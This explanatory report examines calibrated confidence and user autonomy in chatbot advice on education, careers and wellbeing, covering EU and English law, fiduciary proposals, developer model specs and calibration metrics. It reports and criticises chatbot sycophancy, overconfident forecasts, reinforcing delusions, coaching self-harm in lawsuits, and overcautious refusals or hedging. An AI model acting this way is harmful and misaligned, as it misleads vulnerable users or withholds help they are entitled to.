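# Calibrated confidence and user autonomy in AI advice on education, careers and wellbeing

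## What moderate-risk advice is and how it can go wrong

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce fluent replies. People use them to write and look things up, and many also ask them for advice, such as which course to take, whether to accept a job or how to get through a stressful term. Researchers and developers often propose two safeguards for such advice. One is to state a confidence level with the advice. The other is to prompt the model or the user in a way that leaves the decision to the user. Both are meant to reduce overreliance, which means accepting AI advice that is wrong or letting a chatbot make a decision that the person ought to make.

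For example, a small company offers a full-time job to a second-year degree student who worked there over the summer, and it wants an answer within two weeks. She finds her lectures dull and believes her tutor has given up on her. She tells a chatbot all this and asks whether she should leave her degree. Within seconds it replies, warmly and fluently, that openings like this are rare and that she should take the job.

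If the advice is bad, she may lose a year or two and a fair amount of money. She is very unlikely to lose her life or liberty, and she can probably repair the damage with some effort.

### The tier and its edges

Moderate-risk advice is advice whose failure can do meaningful but usually recoverable harm. This is a working definition, not a legal one, and its boundaries are imprecise. Whether advice fits depends on how bad the harm would be, how easily the person could undo it, and what they have to fall back on. Most questions about education, careers and everyday wellbeing fit. Trivial questions, such as which flashcard app to use or what to wear to an interview, carry less risk because a wrong answer wastes only an afternoon. Clinical, legal and crisis questions carry more, such as whether to stop taking an antidepressant, whether to sign a settlement, or what to do when someone is in danger.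 Within the moderate range, swapping one optional module for another is near the bottom and leaving a degree is near the top.

"Moderate" here describes only how much harm advice does when it fails. Regulators tend to consider how likely the harm is as well. *Risk levels*, a guide to the European Union's AI Act by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives the Act's definition of risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Nobody knows that probability beforehand for a question like the student's, so the tier depends on severity alone.

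Reversibility is the easiest of these conditions to overrate. The student is formally allowed to return to university, but three years later, with rent to pay and her classmates gone, she may find that right of little use. A written promise of a year's leave would make the same decision much safer.

The same question can also fall within the moderate-risk tier for one person and outside it for another, depending on their circumstances. Suppose a student leaves her course for a job, and the company withdraws the offer a month later. If she can move back in with her parents, she loses a few months. If she has no savings and no family home, she may lose her housing, and if her visa depends on enrolment, she may have to leave the country.

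The risk in a wellbeing conversation can change partway through. A student may ask how to sleep before exams, which is an ordinary question, and a few messages later write something that suggests she is thinking of suicide. Sleep tips and careful percentages are then no longer relevant, and she needs a person who knows how to handle a crisis. In *Young people are using AI coaches*, Smith and Rickard (2025) describe an expert panel at the University of Melbourne. They note that coaching can cover anything from lifestyle and education to mental health difficulties, and they want AI coaches to guide users back to people when problems arise. They also mention emerging cases in which chatbots reinforced delusional thinking. A provider therefore can't set the risk level by subject once, when the product ships. A person or an automated system has to keep checking for signs that the risk in a conversation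 has changed.

### Where European law draws its lines

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, sorts systems on a different principle. The European Commission describes four levels: practices that the Act bans, high-risk systems, systems that carry a transparency risk, and everything else. General chatbots mostly belong to the transparency level, which the Council of the EU calls "limited risk". Since August 2026 their providers have had to make sure that users know they are dealing with a machine. A company can meet that duty with a line of text, and the line has no bearing on whether the advice is any good. (The bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities apply to chatbots too, and other law, negligence in particular, may ask more of a provider.)

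High-risk systems will face much heavier duties, including risk assessment, logging and human oversight. In education and employment, these systems are chiefly tools that institutions use on people. The Act's list, as reproduced in Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* (consolidated text of July 2026), covers software for deciding admissions, evaluating what students have learned, filtering job applications and deciding on promotion or dismissal. The heavier duties do not apply to these uses yet. Lawmakers postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), because the technical standards and the national authorities were behind schedule.

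Under the Act, therefore, software that grades the student's exams is high-risk, and so is software that ranks her against other applicants for the job, but the chatbot that helps her choose between the degree and the job usually is not. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give similar examples. They classify a system that suggests vacancies through an employment agency's caseworkers as high-risk, but not a platform that recommends degree programmes to school pupils or a tool that ranks vacancies for a jobseeker.

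The European Commission's reasoning depends on who controls the result. A jobseeker starts the tool herself, sees the ranking alone and can ignore it, whereas a caseworker's choice determines which vacancies reach her. This distinction makes good sense as a rule about institutions, but it also assumes that people rely less on a tool when the decision is their own. The Commission expects that caseworkers "may rely heavily on the system" but raises no such concern about the pupil or the jobseeker. Whether people who consult a chatbot alone are any less likely to rely on it is an empirical question, and the case for both safeguards depends on the answer.

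Under the same draft, the European Commission would also treat a general-purpose system, such as a chatbot, as high-risk if its provider presents it as fit for every purpose and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not be enough to exclude them. The classification would depend on uses such as grading or CV screening, and answering the student's question would still not count as a high-risk use. The draft is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

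The Act's closest equivalent to the working definition is a set of criteria in Article 7 (reproduced by Eduverse) that the Commission must weigh before it adds a new use to the high-risk list. They include the intensity of the harm, how many people it could affect, how dependent those people are on the outcome, how vulnerable they are through age, knowledge or economic circumstances, and how easily the result could be reversed. The number of people matters because a popular chatbot can repeat the same mistake to every student who asks, while a careers adviser misleads only one school, so harm that is moderate for each student may be large in total. The Act is also stricter than the working definition on reversibility. It never counts an outcome that damages health as easily reversible, so some bad advice about stress would not qualify as moderate-risk. The Commission could use these criteria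 to add career-guidance tools to the list. It has no obvious way to add wellbeing chatbots, because it can only add uses within the eight areas that the list already covers, and everyday wellbeing is not among them.

### How the advice fails

The most obvious failure is a false fact. The chatbot tells the student that her university will hold her place for two years, when the limit is one. *Irresponsible Counselors* (Bertina and Shakeri, 2026) attributes such errors, known as hallucinations, to the way language models work, since a model has to produce a likely reply even where the data behind it are thin. Developers can train a model to answer "I don't know", which is part of the first safeguard. The student can at least check this kind of fact with one email to the registry.

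She can't check a forecast by emailing someone. "You'll be two years ahead of your classmates" may be a wild guess, and she may never find out how good a guess it was, because she will see only the results of the option she chooses. Bertina and Shakeri, drawing on earlier research into algorithmic advice, describe how someone who can't observe the quality of advice relies on surface cues such as fluent language, a professional-looking interface and a confident tone. Their essay presents an argument without measurements, but it identifies the problem with an overconfident forecast. A chatbot can use the same assured tone for a guess about her career as for the date of a public holiday, and she has no way to tell the two apart.

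Advice can be wrong for her even when every sentence in it is true. Perhaps she has a grant that she must repay if she leaves before the end of the year, and she did not mention it because she did not know it mattered. A human adviser who had helped her apply for the grant would have thought of it at once. The chatbot has only the conversation and any notes the company's software has kept from earlier ones, and nothing in its answer shows that a relevant fact is missing.

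The student's account of her tutor is the only one available, and she gave it on a bad evening. A reply that agrees he has let her down will please her, but it may also make leaving look more reasonable than it is. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means agreeing with users or praising them more than the facts support. Unlike when a circumstance is missing, the student has supplied plenty of information here, but all of it is from her side.

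The remaining failure can happen even when the advice is good. The student takes the job because the chatbot recommended it, and never works out what she wants from a job or a degree. Smith and Rickard complain that many AI platforms tell users what to do instead of helping them decide. One of their panellists had heard from teachers that students who use AI coaches become unwilling to think. These were preliminary reports relayed in a discussion, so they are a reason for concern but only weak evidence.

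This last one is arguably a failure even if the job turns out well. The right choice depends on things only the student can settle, such as how much she minds being poor for another two years, so a recommendation made without them was right only by luck. She will also have to defend the choice, adjust it and perhaps reverse it later, and she will do that badly if she never had reasons of her own. Not every decision is worth agonising over, and people are often glad to save time by leaving decisions to mechanics or travel agents. But these two reasons suggest that people should decide for themselves whether to leave a degree.

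### What each safeguard could fix

Writers on AI oversight usually assume that someone other than the person at risk will check the system. In *AI and Human Oversight*, Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) match the form of oversight to the level of risk, and for high-risk and medium-risk systems they want a human who reviews the output and can correct it. Their examples are loan approvals, predictions of student performance and clinical trials, where an organisation can employ such a reviewer. The student seeking advice has no such reviewer. She is the person at risk and the only one checking the advice, so both safeguards depend on her.

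The first depends on stated confidence, which is how certain a model tells the user it is, either with a number or with a word such as "probably". Stated confidence is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that it matches results. For example, about 70% of the claims a model makes at 70% confidence should turn out true. The second is the autonomy prompt, an instruction to the model or a question to the user that is meant to keep the user's own judgement at work. A developer might instruct the model to set out considerations on both sides before it recommends anything, or the chatbot might ask the student what she would regret more in five years.

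| Failure | What stated confidence could do | What an autonomy prompt could do |
|---|---|---|
| False fact | Mark the claims that she should check | Little, unless it sends her to the registry |
| Overconfident forecast | Replace false assurance with honest odds | Lead her to ask what the forecast rests on |
| Missing circumstance | Help a little, if the model's confidence drops when it has few details about her | Draw the circumstance out with a question |
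| Agreement with a one-sided account | Very little; a high figure could entrench her view | Ask how the tutor would describe the same events |
| Decision never thought through | Nothing, and a high figure could speed the handover | Make her give reasons before she sees a recommendation |

The entry on missing circumstances describes an error that calibration doesn't prevent. Suppose taking the job would be right for seven in ten students who describe themselves as the student with the repayable grant did. A model that states 70% confidence is then perfectly calibrated across that group, but the figure misleads her because she is one of the three in ten for whom the job is wrong. The model could learn this only by asking about her finances.

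Autonomy prompts can also be empty formalities. A chatbot can end any reply with "of course, it's your decision", which is true but leaves the student relying on the same false fact. Useful prompts require some work from her, which busy people may resent or skip.

A safeguard also has to do more than make her suspicious. Appropriate reliance means following good advice and rejecting bad advice. Suppose the student asks the chatbot ten questions over those two weeks and gets eight good answers and two bad ones. If a warning scared her into ignoring all ten, she would avoid both mistakes but miss eight pieces of sound advice, one of which might have been to ask the university for a year's leave. An experiment that counts only how often people follow bad advice would record that warning as a success, so a fair test also has to count how often people reject good advice.

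## What a duty of care would require of an AI adviser

Only the student checks the chatbot's advice, but a legal duty could give the company behind it a reason to check too. A duty of care is an obligation to take reasonable care to avoid foreseeable harm to someone. Doctors and solicitors owe one to the people they advise. The courts have not settled whether the provider of a general chatbot owes one to its users. Even if a provider does owe one, the student would struggle to recover her losses.

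### Suing over a lost year

Suppose the chatbot told her that the university would hold her place for two years, when the limit is one. She left, the company let her go after eighteen months, and by then she had lost her place. A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, a law firm's guide, lists four things she would have to prove in a negligence claim: the provider owed her a duty of care, the provider fell below the required standard, that failure caused her loss, and the loss was sufficiently foreseeable.

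One false answer does not prove that anyone was careless. The student would need evidence about how the provider tested the model, or about whether it could have trained the model to respond that it lacked information about her university's rules. On causation, a court would usually ask whether she would have stayed at university without the false answer. She already found her lectures dull and had a job offer, so the provider would argue that she was leaving anyway.

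The kind of loss is a bigger obstacle. She has lost fees, earnings and time, but nobody has injured her or damaged her property. English courts usually refuse compensation in negligence for purely financial loss, partly because one careless act can cost any number of people money. The main exception is negligent misstatement, which the House of Lords recognised in *Hedley Byrne v Heller* in 1963. Someone who takes on responsibility for a statement can owe a duty to a person who reasonably relies on it, even if the only loss is financial. Her claim therefore depends on showing that the provider took responsibility for what its chatbot told her.

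She could then recover only the losses that the duty covered. The UK Supreme Court set out a six-step test in 2021: whether the law compensates this kind of harm, which risks the duty covered, whether the defendant breached it, whether the breach caused the loss, whether the loss falls within the duty's subject, and whether anything else, such as remoteness, prevents recovery. Wong, in the barristers' magazine *Counsel*, expects the second step to be the hardest for chatbots. The student needs to know how long the university holds a place so that she can tell whether she can come back. The cost of reapplying fits that purpose, but the wages she lost when the company let her go probably don't.

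Forecasts are harder to sue over than statements of fact, because a reasonable prediction can still turn out wrong, but a careless one can create liability. In *Esso v Mardon* (1976), the Court of Appeal held Esso liable for a careless estimate of how much petrol a filling station would sell, since the tenant had relied on the company's far greater knowledge of the trade. A provider that had presented its chatbot as an expert on careers might face the same complaint if the chatbot told a user, "You'll be two years ahead of your classmates."

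### Who made the statement

The best-known chatbot case is the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim from British Columbia. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Air Canada's website chatbot told Moffatt that passengers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. The airline's policy did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt flew at full price and asked for the difference.

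Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. The tribunal member called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. It found that the airline owed a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay C$650.88 in damages.

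Moffatt's claim was much easier than the student's would be. The chatbot represented the company that set the policy and sold the ticket, the error was plainly factual, and the loss was the difference between two prices. A small-claims ruling from Canada also carries little weight in other courts.

England now has fuller guidance, written by lawyers. In July 2026 the government-backed UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published a Legal Statement on unintentional harm, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. The law firm Mills & Reeve notes that the statement does not bind the courts but expects it to influence them.

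The Taskforce reasons that any claim must be against a person or company, because an AI system is not a legal person. According to A&O Shearman, the Taskforce thinks a court would probably attribute a chatbot's statements to a business that presents the chatbot as speaking with its authority, as Air Canada did. It thinks a developer is unlikely to be "making a statement" to users. A provider that labels its output as AI-generated and unreviewed is safer still, although it may be making implied claims about how well it tested the tool. Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) adds that no English court has yet decided whether an AI can make a statement on someone's behalf.

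So the same false sentence could have different legal consequences depending on who runs the chatbot. If the university's own enquiries bot had promised the student two years, she would have a reasonable claim against the university. She would probably have no claim if a general chatbot had made the same promise, even though she would have been no better able to spot the error.

She could instead argue that the provider built its product carelessly. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* reports the Taskforce's view that courts should look for carelessness in design, testing and deployment, not in the output itself. According to Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, the Taskforce considers the developer of a narrowly targeted application likely to be liable for foreseeable harm, while the developer of a general-purpose model is mostly not liable for uses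 that it could not foresee or that nobody had tested enough. A dedicated careers app would therefore carry more legal risk than ChatGPT. But the distinction doesn't fit the largest chatbots well, because one company often builds both the model and the app, and it could hardly call career questions unforeseeable.

Wong is more willing to find a duty. A company that markets its chatbot as an "intelligent assistant" arguably promises something like the service of a human secretary, and Wong thinks it would be odd if a general disclaimer could eliminate that duty. He adds that the question may stay open because a person misinformed by ChatGPT would rarely find it worthwhile to sue OpenAI. This is especially true of moderate-risk advice, where each loss is small compared with the cost of suing.

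### What the American lawsuits are about

The cases brought in the United States mostly concern deaths and other severe harm. *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026) describes the death of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who killed himself after a long romantic exchange with a companion chatbot on Character.AI. His mother sued in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed, including negligence, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury considered what care the company owed him.

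State governments have since sued too, starting in June 2026 with Florida, whose suit was the first by a state against OpenAI according to the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026). Eight more states sued on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They filed separately but coordinated and share lawyers, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The eight states allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to kill themselves or hurt others, and that OpenAI misled the public about its safety testing, Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT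 and will keep improving them. The states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026).

These are still allegations, and even a complete victory for the states would do little to answer the student's question. The eight states are suing under consumer-protection law, which deals with how a company treats and informs the public, so they do not need to prove that OpenAI owed each user careful advice about a degree. Florida's complaint is slightly more relevant. State AG Report's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* lists cognitive decline and behavioural addiction among the risks that the company allegedly failed to warn about, and the claim about cognitive decline is at least partly about relying on a chatbot too much.

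The absence of lawsuits over bad career advice is not evidence that the advice is harmless. Someone who leaves a course and regrets it may never realise that a false statement in a chat influenced her decision, and has little to gain from suing if she does.

### The adviser as a fiduciary

Some scholars want AI advisers to have a fiduciary duty, which is a stricter standard than negligence. A fiduciary, such as a trustee or a lawyer, has power over another person's interests and must use it for that person's benefit. In *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, Erickson (2026) acknowledges that current law imposes no such duty on chatbots but argues that it should, because companies design them to come across as trusted advisers.

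Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, gives the more detailed argument. A developer has continuing control over matters central to users' welfare, and users can't protect themselves against how it uses that control and come to rely on it over time. The relationship is fiduciary because the developer undertakes to act in the user's interest. Lange argues that a developer does this through design, by building a system that expresses concern for users and invites their trust. The argument covers extended use, so it would apply to a general assistant that the student has used for months and told about her life, but might not apply to a single anxious question.

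Four duties follow. *Loyalty* means the developer must not put its own interests, such as keeping people chatting, above the user's. *Care* means it must use competent and informed judgement, which includes trying to find out what it needs to know. *Good faith* means it may act only for purposes that fit the relationship the user entered. *Candour* means it must tell the user the facts she needs to protect herself.

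Lange applies these duties to organisations. The remedies include separating the teams that pursue engagement from those that shape the model's behaviour, monitoring large numbers of conversations for gradual harm, and telling users before a system changes. Confidence statements and autonomy prompts can also be derived from the duties, though neither is among these remedies.

Candour requires an adviser to say how confident it is. If the claim about the two-year limit is a guess, the student needs to know that when she reads it, so that she can protect herself. Lange similarly argues that a warning about sycophancy at sign-up fails because people forget it or assume that the present conversation is an exception. For the same reason, a line in the terms of service about possible errors would not fulfil the duty. The stated confidence also has to be calibrated, because a chatbot that attaches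 90% to a guess misleads her more than one that gives no figure.

Care requires an adviser to ask about the student's circumstances. An adviser who recommends leaving a degree without asking about money, a repayable grant or the possibility of a year's leave has not made an informed judgement, even if the recommendation turns out well. Lange similarly says that a developer that could have learned about a harm but didn't has breached the duty, however good its decisions were. The autonomy prompts that draw out missing facts would help to meet this duty, while those about what she wants serve good faith better, because she came for help with her own decision. Loyalty depends more on training. A company breaches loyalty if it knows its model flatters users and leaves it that way because flattery brings them back, whatever the chatbot asks the student.

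Lange's proposal faces serious objections, which he cites from Khan and Pozen's criticism of treating digital platforms as fiduciaries. They argue that the companies' business models conflict with users' interests, that such duties are hard to enforce across millions of people, and that the fiduciary label may prevent stronger regulation. Lange responds by limiting his theory to extended use of assistants and presenting it as a complement to regulation. This narrows the conflict of interest but doesn't remove it. Lange himself says that commercial chatbots have divided loyalties wherever retention or revenue metrics shape their training, and that current methods struggle to separate the company's interests from the user's. His proposed safeguards depend on engineers learning to separate them, and the conflicted activity must stop if the conflict can't be neutralised.

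### A duty written into statute

Legislators could also impose a duty of care directly. Fraser and colleagues propose one for providers of companion chatbots, who would have to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm and act in users' best interests. They want the duty to be open-ended because they think existing rules address particular dangers, such as suicidal content, but not the underlying imbalance of power between a company and the people who have come to depend on it. They argue that those who profit from other people's reliance should owe them something in return.

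Only part of the proposal carries over to moderate-risk advice. The deaths that make it urgent have no counterpart in bad career advice, but the principle about reliance applies to any chatbot that people consult regularly. A statute could also address small harms spread across many people, which negligence law handles badly. If a popular model tells ten thousand students the wrong deadline, none of them may have a claim worth bringing, but a regulator could act on the total harm.

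The main difficulty with a duty of care is that it is vague. Fraser and colleagues expect companies to demand clear limits on their liability, and they describe how similar pressure turned Britain's plan for a broad online duty of care into fairly specific rules, with protection for companies that comply. They would accept detailed guidance as long as following all of it did not prove that a company had met its duty. The vagueness might harm users more in ordinary advice than in a crisis. If a provider unsure of its liability refuses to discuss degrees, many people lose useful help, whereas a refusal to discuss suicide methods does little harm to anyone.

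### What the companies ask of their models

Two leading developers already publish standards that resemble parts of these duties. In the constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to be calibrated and open about its own confidence, and to respect people's choices about their own lives, including ones Claude would not make. Anthropic considers reliance acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, as someone might who wants a piece of code but has no wish to learn programming. It also warns against needless caveats and asks for frank advice that suits the person's situation and comes from care rather than defensive caution.

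In the 2025 versions of the Model Spec, its rules for how models should behave, OpenAI asks models to express uncertainty whenever doing so would or should affect what the user does, and to take more care when the stakes are high, but still to give an answer. Its sample phrases range from "I'm certain" to "I don't know". A model that sees a conflict between a request and the user's longer-term goals should point this out briefly, then respect the user's decision. In October 2025 OpenAI added guidance against encouraging isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant, which is a different problem from users handing it a decision.

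In their published documents, both companies accept that an adviser should be honest about its confidence and leave the choice with the user. Whether their models behave this way has to be measured. The documents give users no right to compensation, and Fraser and colleagues object that this kind of self-regulation is neither enforceable nor transparent. The documents could still matter in court. A&O Shearman expects judges to consult industry guidance when they decide what reasonable care requires, and a developer would find it awkward to call calibrated advice impractical after publishing a rule in favour of it.

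### When the user wants a verdict

The student asked whether she should leave. If the chatbot replies by asking what she would regret more in five years, she may reasonably feel that it has avoided her question. She may also feel patronised, since she is an adult and didn't ask for an exercise in reflection. Lange's account partly supports this complaint. In one of his examples, a developer makes its assistant push back on users more often, purely because it believes this is good for them. The developer announces the change and loses business because of it. Lange still finds a breach of good faith, because users never authorised the developer to impose its own view of how they should live.

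The complaint applies to questions meant to improve her thinking, not to those whose answers may change the advice. Asking whether she has a grant to repay is no more paternalistic than a doctor asking about allergies. The chatbot can still offer questions meant to improve her thinking, without requiring her to answer them before it gives advice. Erickson, answering a similar worry about autonomy, wants the chatbot to act as an adviser and not as a moral authority. Such an adviser can have an opinion. It could tell her that in her position it would ask for a year's leave before resigning her place, that it is fairly sure of this but much less sure about the job, and that a good deal depends on how she feels about the subject. This gives her a verdict and leaves the decision to her. The chatbot is being evasive if she then asks for a straight answer and it responds with another question.

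The other objection is that hedges protect the company. Lawyers do recommend them for that purpose. Shoosmiths' *New tech old law part 2*, for example, advises organisations to make clear that their chatbot's output may be inaccurate. On the Taskforce's reading of English law, a clear disclaimer makes a court less likely to hold the provider responsible for a statement. But a warning under every answer does not help the student decide which answer to check.

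Unlike a disclaimer, a calibrated statement expresses more confidence when the model has better grounds. A provider that uses such statements honestly must therefore sometimes let its chatbot say "I'm sure" and accept the blame when it is wrong. As a rough test, if a chatbot sounds as doubtful about the date of a public holiday as about a student's prospects in five years, its hedging is of no use to her.

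The incentive to hedge too much would remain even under a duty of care. A user who ignored a specific warning might recover less in damages, although the Taskforce thinks courts are less likely to blame a private user than a business. Courts also mostly see people who followed bad advice, and a student who disregarded good advice because of constant hedging is very unlikely to sue.

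## What calibrated confidence means for advice without an answer key

Nobody can tell from a single answer whether a chatbot is calibrated. If it says the student has an 80% chance of getting her place back and the university refuses, the forecast may still have been a good one. Calibration is a property of a set of statements, so an evaluator needs to collect many of them and record which turned out true. This is easy for trivia or arithmetic, where the evaluator has an answer key. Many of the student's questions don't have an answer key yet, and some can never have one.

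### Scoring a hundred forecasts

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1.}$$

This puts the match between confidence and results into symbols. Real models never achieve it exactly, so researchers measure how far they fall short. A common measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The evaluator sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, finds the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

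$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N} \, \left| \text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b \right|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$ and $N$ is the total.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between each stated probability $f$ and the result $y$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i} (f_i - y_i)^2$$

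A perfect forecaster scores 0, and lower is better.

Suppose a careers adviser makes 100 checkable forecasts, such as whether an applicant will get an interview. The adviser states 90% confidence in 50 of them, of which 35 come true, and 60% confidence in the other 50, of which 30 come true. The 90% forecasts were right only 70% of the time, a gap of 0.20, while the 60% forecasts had no gap. Each group is half of the total, so the calibration error is the average of the two gaps, 0.10.

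For the Brier score, each 90% forecast adds 0.01 when right and 0.81 when wrong, so the 50 forecasts at 90% total 12.5. Each 60% forecast adds 0.16 when right and 0.36 when wrong, and these total 12.0. Dividing the combined 24.5 by 100 forecasts gives 0.245.

If the adviser had said 70% wherever it said 90%, the calibration error would be zero and the Brier score would fall to 0.225. Its stated confidence would be accurate, although it would have no more information about the applicants.

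The score improves because the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster does best on average by reporting its true probability. If an event has a 70% chance and the adviser states $q$, the expected penalty is $0.7(1-q)^2 + 0.3q^2$, which is lowest at $q = 0.7$. Without the squares, the expected penalty would be $0.7 - 0.4q$, and the adviser would do best by claiming certainty. This property also makes the Brier score useful as a training reward, as in Lee and Lee's *RL-ARC* (2026).

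### Calibration without information

The adviser could also give every forecast 65% confidence. It would be perfectly calibrated, because 65 of the 100 forecasts come true, but nobody could tell from its confidence which forecasts to trust. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) make the same point in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, using a model that assigns 0.6 confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time.

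What this adviser lacks is resolution, which is the extent to which forecasts at different confidence levels come true at different rates. Hebling Vieira (2026), in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition*, sets out the standard way to separate it from calibration:

$$\text{Brier} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}$$

Reliability is the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the success rate at that confidence, so a lower figure is better, despite the name. Resolution is the average squared gap between the success rate at each confidence level and the overall success rate. Uncertainty depends only on the events, and here it is 0.65 × 0.35, or 0.2275. The last row of the table adds a better-informed adviser who answers the same 100 questions. This adviser says 90% for 50 events, of which 45 happen, and 40% for the other 50,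 of which 20 happen.

| What the adviser says | Calibration error | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or 60% | 0.10 | 0.0200 | 0.0025 | 0.2450 |
| 70% or 60% | 0 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.2250 |
| 65% every time | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2275 |
| 90% or 40%, better informed | 0 | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.1650 |

The original adviser has some information, but it scores worse than an adviser with none that says 65% every time. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) explains that a useful forecaster has to beat the uncertainty term, which is the score for always stating the average. The original adviser doesn't beat it because overconfidence worsens its score more than its information improves it.

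Anyone with the adviser's records can correct its overconfidence by reading "90%" as "70%". Relabelling wouldn't make the 65% adviser useful, because that adviser needs information that distinguishes one case from another. Even the 70%-or-60% adviser has a tiny advantage, and with only 50 forecasts at each level, luck alone could easily produce a ten-point difference.

Each measure can also mislead when reported alone. *The Calibration Generalization Gap* (2022) notes that calibration error depends on how the evaluator groups forecasts into bins. If an adviser's 90% forecasts come true 70% of the time and an equal number of 60% forecasts come true 80% of the time, the error is 0.20 with separate bins but zero with a single bin, because the mistakes cancel out. According to *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026), resolution doesn't measure whether forecasts point in the right direction,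 so a forecaster who always predicts the opposite of what happens gets the highest possible score.

Low resolution is a practical problem for language models. Yona, Geva and Matias simulated a nearly perfectly calibrated model that got 25% of its answers wrong. It separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as studies have found real models do. To cut its errors to 5% by declining to answer when its confidence was low, it would have had to withhold 52% of its correct answers. Yona and colleagues conclude that a model should often give doubtful answers and say that they are doubtful.

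### Four kinds of statement in one reply

Suppose the chatbot tells the student: "Your university will hold your place for two years. Small companies usually keep their summer hires for at least eighteen months. You can afford to leave. A regular wage matters more than finishing a degree you find dull, so you should leave." Confidence means something different for each part of this reply.

The sentence about her place makes a claim that someone can look up. Confidence in it is the chance that it is true, and an evaluator could score thousands of similar claims, so everything above about calibration applies. Still, a chatbot with web access should link to the university's rule rather than give a percentage, unless it can't find the page or suspects that the page is out of date.

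The sentence about summer hires is a forecast with a base rate, which is how often something happens in a group of similar cases. If 60 in 100 such hires stay for eighteen months, 60% is a reasonable figure to give her. The event has to be clear enough for someone to check, such as "you'll still work there in eighteen months" rather than "you'll do well there". Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012) observe in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* that research on forecasting is effectively limited to events of this kind. The chatbot should also name the group behind its figure, because the student belongs to several groups whose rates may differ, such as people hired by small companies, people hired in this industry and people who left a degree to take the job.

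A base rate may still leave most of the differences between people unexplained. *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition in which hundreds of researchers tried to predict American children's school grades at age 15. They had 12,942 survey responses per family, collected between the child's birth and age 9. The best entry scored 0.19 on a scale where 0 means predicting the average for everyone and 1 means perfect prediction. On the same scale, the 70%-or-60% adviser would score about 0.01 and the better-informed one about 0.27. Grades six years ahead are probably harder to predict than a job over eighteen months, and newer methods may do better. But the result is a good reason to doubt a chatbot's prediction about a stranger's life when it comes with 95% confidence.

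When a chatbot tells a student "You can afford to leave", it is guessing about her circumstances. The guess is either right or wrong, and she is much better placed to know which. A percentage would describe everyone who sends a message like hers, so it would be little use to someone who could check her own bank balance. The chatbot should ask her, or at least state its assumption, such as "if you have no grant to repay".

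The claim that a wage matters more than finishing a dull degree is a value judgement. Decision analysts sometimes imagine a clairvoyant who knows every measurable fact, past and future, but has no judgement of their own. The clairvoyant could tell the student whether the company will still employ her in eighteen months, but not whether the job would make up for leaving the degree unfinished. The Brier score can't be used to assess this value judgement, because it requires a result $y$ for every forecast and the judgement will never have one.

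"You should leave" depends on all four kinds of statement at once, so the chatbot shouldn't attach a percentage to it. If it said it was 80% sure, the student couldn't tell whether that meant the chance that she keeps the job, the share of careers advisers who would agree, or how often the model would give the same answer if asked again.

The claim "in five years you'll be glad you left" is checkable, since a researcher could ask her in five years. With enough surveys of people who left their degrees, a chatbot could give it a calibrated probability. But she might have been just as glad if she had stayed, and nobody can observe both outcomes. The forecast also assumes that feeling glad in five years is what she should aim for, which is for her to decide. The chatbot can offer the probability as a forecast about her feelings, as long as it doesn't present it as the probability that leaving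 is right.

An AI adviser can still call a recommendation firm or tentative, if it explains that firm advice would not change with anything the user is likely to add and tentative advice might.

### Faithful uncertainty

Even without an answer key, an evaluator can check whether a model's wording matches how consistently it answers. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) introduces a measure of this. A model expresses uncertainty faithfully when its stated confidence tracks its intrinsic confidence, whether or not the answer is right.

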